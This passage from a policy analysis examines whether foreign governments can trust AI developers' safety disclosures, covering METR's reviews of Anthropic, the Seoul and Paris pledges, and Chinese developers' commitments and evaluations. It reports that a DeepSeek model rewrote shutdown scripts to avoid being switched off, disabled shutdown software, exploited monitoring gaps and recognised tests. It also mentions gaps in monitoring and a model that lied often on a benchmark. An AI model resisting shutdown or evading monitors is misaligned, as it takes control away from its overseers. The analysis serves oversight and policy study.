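METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

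So the public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

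On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The company and an informed evaluator could reasonably disagree, from much the same data, about whether the threshold had been met, even though such a threshold can look clear-cut to a foreign government.

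Before the August report, METR had faulted the same part of Anthropic's February risk report. Its May 2026 review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and people's tendency to answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that although the report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, it relied substantially on non-public evidence.

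These criticisms give a sceptical government more reason to trust METR, because it could learn little from an evaluator that always agreed with the company it was evaluating. They are also a reason to be cautious about risk reports that nobody outside the company has reviewed.

### The transparency dilemma

As Anthropic's explanation for its redactions suggests, the details that would convince a rival government are often the ones that would help it catch up or attack. This transparency dilemma is particularly severe for public documents, because every foreign laboratory can also read whatever a company publishes for a foreign ministry.

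The dilemma extends beyond capabilities. A complete list of the holes that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring would help a foreign government judge how well OpenAI controls its agents, but it would also help that government's hackers get past the monitoring. Results on biological weapons have the same drawback, since a precise account of where a model helped is close to a guide for using it.

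The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if a seller can prove a product's quality at no cost, buyers should assume the worst when the seller stays silent, because a seller of good products would have shown the proof. The argument does not hold when proof is costly to the seller, so an analyst cannot assume the worst about a redaction if disclosure would have revealed the company's trade secrets.

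Suppose a company would redact harmless evidence with probability 0.8, to protect its secrets, and alarming evidence with probability 0.95 (both numbers are invented). An analyst who initially thought the two kinds of evidence equally likely would, after seeing a redaction, lower the chance that the evidence is harmless only from 50% to 46%. This is good for Anthropic, because readers should not treat its redactions as an admission, but it also means that a company with something alarming to hide can claim to be protecting its secrets.

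One way around the dilemma is to let a trusted outsider see everything and publish only a verdict. METR's assessment is an example, and its verdict is more informative than Anthropic's own sentence about a factor of 2. But the outsider then holds the secrets too, and an evaluator that works with several leading developers is an obvious target for foreign spies. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

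The foreign government also has to trust the outsider. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It belongs to a consortium run by a US government standards agency and to a California state task force on cybersecurity. It also works with the British AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office. These ties will probably reassure officials in London or Brussels, but officials in Beijing may see an American organisation vouching for an American company.

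The home government has options that a foreign one lacks. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. If it did, the American government could learn what METR had to leave out, while other governments would still have only the redacted version. This might even make a rival more anxious, since the rival would have to guess at evidence that it knew the American government had seen.

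### Scoring the disclosures

Comparative indices save an analyst some work by scoring many companies on one scale. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The large frontier developers were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

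A worried government would ask about computing power and how models are later used. A high score on the index also does not necessarily mean that a company's disclosures reassure other states. IBM has the top score, but few foreign governments fear its models, so its openness does little to reassure anyone.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, publishes a broader measure, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, three of them Chinese, got a D or slightly lower. Chinese developers have begun to publish more of their own test results, and Tencent has issued a system card. The overall grades combine what a company discloses with how well the experts think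 it behaves, so a foreign ministry would want the separate marks for information sharing.

Neither index shows whether a disclosure is accurate or complete. Anthropic would presumably earn the same credit for discussing acceleration in its August report whether it wrote "roughly two" or "less than two".

### Companies testing each other

A competitor has the skill to test a model and a motive to find its faults, so a clean result from a competitor would be more convincing than one from the developer. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results.

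OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reports that the agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary programming interface. Both promised not to keep the other's data. The deal did not cover unreleased models.

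*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies got as far as contracts before abandoning the talks for unknown reasons. One possible obstacle, Ehsan suggests, is that a tester could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Another possible obstacle is that a competitor's written warning that a model is dangerous would be evidence in a future lawsuit if the company released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that the liability would be enormous.

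The liability would have made the tests more credible abroad, because a company that ignored a warning would have had something to lose. But testers would have had access only to commercial models, so they could not have told a foreign government anything about the stronger ones, which is the largest gap in the system card. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other without making anyone much safer. A foreign reader would have further reason for doubt because both companies are from the same country.

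Some governments do not have to rely on company disclosures alone. Britain's AI Security Institute will keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, after an interruption by the White House (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a standards organisation that the three companies hope to launch by early 2027, without government oversight. Independence from Washington might make it slightly more acceptable to foreign governments, but its founders would still be three American companies setting standards for their own products.

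## The Seoul commitments and other cross-border company pledges

A foreign government may find a pledge easier to trust if companies from several countries have made it, because the pledge is then more than one country's standard. The Seoul commitments are the best test of this so far. Their signatories include both Chinese and American companies, and most signatories have had two and a half years to keep or break their promises.

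### What the companies promised

Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and announced on the first day that 16 organisations had agreed to the commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three promised outcomes: companies will manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

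Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and explain how the company chose them. The company also has to check whether its models have reached the thresholds. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below them.

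The promise to stop is strong as written, and it contains no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, so a company with high thresholds might never have to stop. Companies may also change how they meet the outcomes as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly, but nobody is assigned to decide whether the new approach still meets them.

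### Who gets the information

Companies are supposed to tell the public how they carry out their promises. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details, as appropriate, with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. Where appropriate, home governments also have a say in the thresholds, and companies should consider the results of those governments' tests.

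The text gives foreign governments no such privileges. For example, it lets OpenAI decide whether to treat the British or Chinese government as a trusted actor. A government that OpenAI does not treat as one gets only the information available to journalists.

A rival state may even grow more anxious if it knows that the home government could have seen information the rival has not, as with the subpoena that Mowshowitz proposed. The clause makes sense as a safety measure, because a home government is usually best placed to act on a dangerous model. But it does little for reassurance between states, which depends on what the other side can see.

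### Who kept the promise to publish

Four companies joined after the summit, which made 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which of them have published a framework.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later | Missing from METR's list in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA | IBM, Inflection AI |
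| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| France | Mistral AI | | Mistral AI |

METR counted 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories. It was looking for documents about evaluating and managing severe AI risks, so it left out IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The 12 came from nine of the eleven American signatories and three of the other nine, but none from the Chinese signatories. A missing framework is not always a sign of bad faith, because the commitments apply only to frontier models, which some signatories may not build.

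METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the contents of the twelve documents but does not grade them, and it warns that listing a document is not an endorsement. Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The Seoul text arguably calls for all three, but only six companies had all of them: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

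Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Vague wording in some of the frameworks made it hard to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its promises. For a foreign government, this is a more serious defect than a missing document, because a promise that nobody can catch a company breaking offers little reassurance.

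### Late, weakened and disputed promises

When the deadline passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promise.

xAI had published a draft that month, made up largely of placeholders. Its full framework came in August, six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a later article for the same group. This version did have a clear limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company explained that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

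OpenAI's dispute was over the wording of its framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" for cybersecurity. Critics argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level, which OpenAI seemed not to have fully applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. Google had a similar dispute the same month over whether an upgraded model needed new published tests. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle such questions before a release.

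The most important retreat was from companies' pledges to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three elements. The institute did not grade the other two, Microsoft and G42. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework.

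Anthropic's retreat is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which lets companies change how they meet the outcomes but makes no exception for when a competitor has a dangerous model. Explaining the change, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise makes a company's test results harder for a foreign reader to trust, because the more the company would lose by reaching a threshold, the more reason it has to conclude that its model has not reached it.

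Companies that fell short got bad grades and bad press, but little else. The Seoul text provides for no penalty, and neither host government had kept any power to impose one. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley, to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but Politico had reported in April that three of them had yet to give the agreed access.

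Other voluntary promises have also had an uneven record. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to a report by an international panel of experts, described one study of them. Companies did best on marking AI-made content and worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a model. Foreign governments would probably have preferred the reverse, since a stolen model could end up with anyone.

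### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers.

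A foreign analyst can therefore compare two companies' answers to the same question, which is difficult with safety frameworks that each company organises differently. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a company can complete the questionnaire without promising to stop at any level of risk. The Future of Life Institute counts participation as one of its ten indicators of information sharing. This seems about right, because taking part shows some willingness to explain oneself and not much more. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so Chinese officials had no part in choosing the questions.

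### The Paris Call

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has governments among its signatories. President Emmanuel Macron hosted it on 9 November 2026. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed on the first day, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included Sakana AI.

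The developers among the signatories promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Those two stages are relevant to a foreign government worried about unreleased models. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

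The Paris Call also covers warnings between governments about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, which is closer to an ordinary confidence-building measure than anything in the Seoul text. But its wording is weak. The signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening such arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no deadlines. It also sets no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, along with a French safety group's complaint that the declaration lacked teeth. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union had set a goal at the Seoul summit of developing shared thresholds by early 2025.

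Even the agreed text differs between governments' published versions. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The omission may be a clerical error, but a rival state could not tell from these versions whether all the signatories had endorsed verification, which it would care about more than almost anything else in the declaration.

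The absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta from the signatories matters more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so the American government knew the terms. Google's absence is harder to interpret, because a few weeks later it signed the Dumfries House Principles, a British-sponsored pledge to build AI that is safe and stays under human control. Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI also signed that pledge, and it is unclear whether it binds any of them, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

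Companies do accept deadlines when their own government asks. LaCasse also reports that the White House and major AI developers agreed in early December on dates for four earlier commitments. The developers are to have safety teams and outside evaluation partnerships by 31 December, and internal controls and compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing a date are unknown, but outsiders will be able to see whether a company has missed one.

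### What a shared text adds

The Seoul text gives foreign governments a common standard for identifying companies that have fallen short. Separate company policies don't, because each company sets its own standard. An analyst can check which of the 20 companies published a policy and compare each policy with the same few requirements. The analyst learns more from that record than from the signatures, because keeping the promise took more effort than signing it.

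The analyst has to rely on volunteers for that record, however. METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute are all private groups with American roots, and none of them can demand documents from a company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that Anthropic and G42 have committed to commission outside reviews of their compliance, though each company would still choose and pay its reviewer.

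A shared text could also have reassured each company that its competitors would stop too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the company's retreat by saying it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But on paper the commitment was not unilateral, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the same promise to stop. Anthropic evidently did not expect that promise to restrain them, and it may have been right. Some strong competitors, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had never signed it.

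According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Companies in both countries signed the Seoul commitments, but each company chose its own limits and nobody verified compliance. If the companies will not rely on one another's unverified promises, a rival government has little reason to rely on them either.

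## Chinese developers' commitments and safety reports

American officials have only a short record from which to judge whether Chinese companies keep safety promises, because Zhipu AI (Z.ai), a large supplier of language models to Chinese businesses, was the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and thinks their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Several of China's best-known developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, made similar promises in a Chinese document seven months after the summit.

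### The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), and only one of them had joined the earlier Seoul commitments. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The two texts differ mainly in what each leaves out.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
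| Red-teaming for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about models' capabilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Staff and structures responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Risk thresholds at which a company must stop | Yes, though each company sets its own | No |
| Safety measures for open-source projects | No specific clause | Yes |
| Security of data and critical infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |

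The lack of thresholds, or red lines, is a serious gap for a foreign government, which cannot point to any level of danger at which the signatories promised to stop. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years, did not want to seem to be overregulating again.

The open-source clause partly makes up for this. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If such a model proves good at hacking, its developer can't take it back from people who have downloaded it, so a foreign government has reason to care what the developer checked before release. However, the clause specifies only "appropriate" measures.

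The other big difference is that government-linked bodies backed the text. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the result. Singer argues that this gives the promises more weight than a purely private pledge, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities and sometimes become law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations that later became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

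China can issue its own text without rejecting the international one. It launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and Singer sees the December commitments as part of the same habit of establishing a Chinese version of an idea before joining others in it.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

The commitments were reissued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that mainly represents the country in discussions abroad. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) noted in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round.

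A reader commented under their article that this was highly misleading. The reader said that the "second round" was only the AIIA's plan for future work, which no company had signed yet, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the original promises. Someone who believed the article would have thought that DeepSeek was backing away from those promises. DeepSeek's conduct since then makes that less likely, but the dispute shows how easily a foreign analyst could misread a missing signature.

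In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents under the AIIA, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. The same month, CAICT extended its safety benchmark to deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. CAICT can get companies to take its tests because it works with the AIIA, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But it has usually published the results without naming the companies, and in 2025 it published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models. The tests are much less reassuring to foreign governments than to Beijing, because foreign governments can't find out whose model failed, while Beijing presumably can.

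Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* rated one of the three, Z.ai, as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. Z.ai seems to have done some safety work without producing the document it had promised.

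### The Shanghai AI Lab framework

The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the kind of framework the Seoul text asks for before the companies did. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, released in July 2025, sets out how a developer should monitor and manage severe risks. They also tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and used "yellow lines" and "red lines" to mark how close a model was to each danger.

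Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark saw the findings as a sign of convergence with American and British work, in both the risks studied and the methods used. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so a British official could understand the results more easily than if the laboratory had invented its own methods.

According to DIGITIMES, the laboratory also warned in its research that AI systems might copy their code onto other machines without human oversight, and singled out two models from DeepSeek, a national champion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a successor to the risk analysis, followed in February 2026.

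Shanghai AI Lab cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow its framework. It can influence official standards through its director, Zhou Bowen, who since March 2026 has chaired the AI safety working group of TC260, China's main standards body in this field. In December 2026, DeepSeek took categories of red lines for its own policy from the second version of the framework.

### Safety results for 31 of 857 releases

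The most widely quoted figure on Chinese disclosure is that only 3.6% of model releases came with published safety results. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the findings.

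It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of the 857 releases. Only nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had such a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result for the particular model.

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, described the 3.6% as releases "accompanied by" a published safety report. That phrase is too generous, because 22 of the 31 results appeared only after launch, when anyone could already have started misusing the model.

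In other ways the figure may be too harsh. It counts a minor variant the same as a flagship model, and it includes releases from as far back as 2021, when publishing such results was less common everywhere. SemiAnalysis also acknowledged that companies might have tested in private. DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that Chinese companies tend to avoid publicising risks because a model with a reputation for danger has trouble with regulators and investors. A foreign government can't infer that the 813 releases without published results went untested, but they gave it no reassurance, because it learned nothing about their safety from the companies.

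### Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent

The count ended on 15 September 2026, just before most of the changes that make it look dated. One exception was Z.ai, which launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The speed of the improvement had surprised Z.ai. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from further training, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*.

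Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks and spent two weeks evaluating the model with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai's precautions were temporary, and the model's weights are now public.

For other governments, the 14-day delay worked somewhat like the 21 days' notice of major military exercises required by the Helsinki Final Act, except that published weights stay available after the event. The security partners may all have been Chinese, in which case the notice was less useful to other countries, whose defenders would have had the warning but no early access to the model.

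Moonshot AI went further in one respect by reducing the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This is a stronger signal of restraint than a document, because an aggressor would want to keep those capabilities. But defenders use the same capabilities to find flaws in their own systems, so the reduction also makes the model less useful to honest customers. Moonshot could also keep a stronger version for itself or the Chinese state, and foreigners would have no way of knowing.

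Tencent launched its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised to release the weights and a system card within days (Tencent 2026). The 81-page card includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. To make misuse less likely, Tencent trained the model on defensive security data and limited the cybersecurity data it used (Chang 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*). Other governments can test this claim, because a foreign laboratory can download Hy4 and measure how well it attacks software.

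The announcement could also alarm a foreign reader. Tencent said that Hy4 was "advancing into the next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning that the model helps to develop better AI. The example it gave was modest, as Hy4 had improved the training infrastructure for smaller models of the same design. Still, a government that fears an intelligence explosion would see one of China's largest technology companies advertising progress towards it while presenting itself as responsible.

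### DeepSeek's commissioned evaluation

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test the 13 August version of its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

Concordia tested V4 Pro in five areas (cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control) and found that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all of them. V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make certain laboratory work easier for untrained people. The US government's CAISI (2026) had tested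 V4 Pro in April and put its general capabilities about eight months behind the frontier, so Chinese and American testers agree at least that DeepSeek was not in the lead.

The findings on safeguards were worse. Without external guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. When attackers adapted their methods to get past its defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the danger. But guardrails run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with the downloaded weights, so a foreign government should pay most attention to the results without them.

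The shutdown figures may not reflect real use. Concordia noticed that the model often recognised typical benchmarks of this kind as tests, so it might behave better or worse outside them. Other evidence supports the figures, however. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI-safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model safer than earlier versions, but still able to disable software meant to shut it down and to exploit gaps in monitoring.

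DeepSeek let an outside evaluator, Concordia, publish embarrassing results, which is more than most Chinese developers had done. But the evaluation was much shallower than METR's at Anthropic. Concordia used only the ordinary programming interface and saw nothing of DeepSeek's unreleased models or its rate of progress. Concordia also has several roles in a small field. It tested DeepSeek for a fee, helped write the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines, and publishes one of the main English newsletters on Chinese AI safety. None of this makes its findings wrong, but a cautious foreign ministry would want a second evaluator. It can often commission one because the weights of DeepSeek's models are public.

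### DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model approved for DeepSeek's own website or API needs separate approval before the company publishes the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each risk.

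| Tier | The model's capability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | An analysis of red lines, mitigation measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Committee approval and an analysis showing a safety margin below the red lines |

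When DeepSeek considers a model for open release, it tests the model without guardrails. Its safety evaluators work separately from the team that manages releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability (凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026)).

The tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose that, on an invented scale of hacking ability, the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the leading closed models score 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 would be L2. If another company then released an open-weight model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model would become L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. This is partly reasonable, because anyone who wanted a model that scores 65 could already download a better one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release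 would make the next one easier to justify.

American progress has a similar effect on the top tier. A DeepSeek model that scores 85 would be L3 while the best closed models score 80, but only L2 once they score 90. As OpenAI and Anthropic sell more dangerous models, DeepSeek can therefore publish more dangerous models without meeting its strictest condition.

The red lines are meant to set a limit that stays fixed whatever competitors do. They are hard to check from outside, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and has not promised to publish its full analysis for top-tier models. The tiers apply only to releases, while the Seoul text also covers development. DeepSeek has now published something closer to a Seoul-style framework than Z.ai had by mid-2026, although only Z.ai signed the Seoul text.

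### Foreign governments, foreign customers or Beijing

Foreign customers are a more plausible audience for these documents than foreign governments, and little in the texts suggests that they were written mainly for governments. A company that wants European businesses to use its models has a clear reason to adopt European categories. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term for the most severe dangers of general-purpose AI, and the EU's code of practice for such models names nearly the same four risks as DeepSeek. Concordia mentions that the European AI Office selected it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators.

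The signs of Beijing's influence are at least as strong. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release (CNAS 2026). In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang 2026) described an emerging official approach in which developers could freely release basic models, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Z.ai announced its two-week delay the day after the article appeared. DeepSeek's three tiers differ from the government's but are based on the same idea.

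DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, with a chair and two deputies, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This matches the seven-member minimum that China set for such committees in its 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science and technology. A developer whose business depends on open weights has good reason to show that it can screen its own releases before a ministry decides to screen them instead.

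A foreign government can still learn from a document written for someone else. DeepSeek would probably risk more by misleading Chinese regulators than by misleading the US State Department, so a document written for those regulators may be more honest about criminals and accidents than one written to win over Washington. But such a document, like Anthropic's system cards, would not reveal what the developer's own government does with the models.

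### Whether the promises are sincere

Sceptics can point out that for almost two years Chinese companies promised a good deal but published little. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the new safety association had taken little substantive action, and that the real test would be whether it could move China from talking about frontier risks to reducing them. Within China, 刘 also expressed doubt in the report on DeepSeek's policy, cautioning that it remained to be seen whether companies would strictly keep promises they had written themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

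Singer's argument about government backing is the best reply to the sceptics. A Chinese company that ignores a pledge its industry ministry supports could damage its relations with that ministry, whereas an American company that drops a voluntary promise mostly risks bad press. The open-source clause of December 2024 offers some support for this view, because the Seoul text had no equivalent and Z.ai and DeepSeek have since tightened their practice most visibly in how they release open weights.

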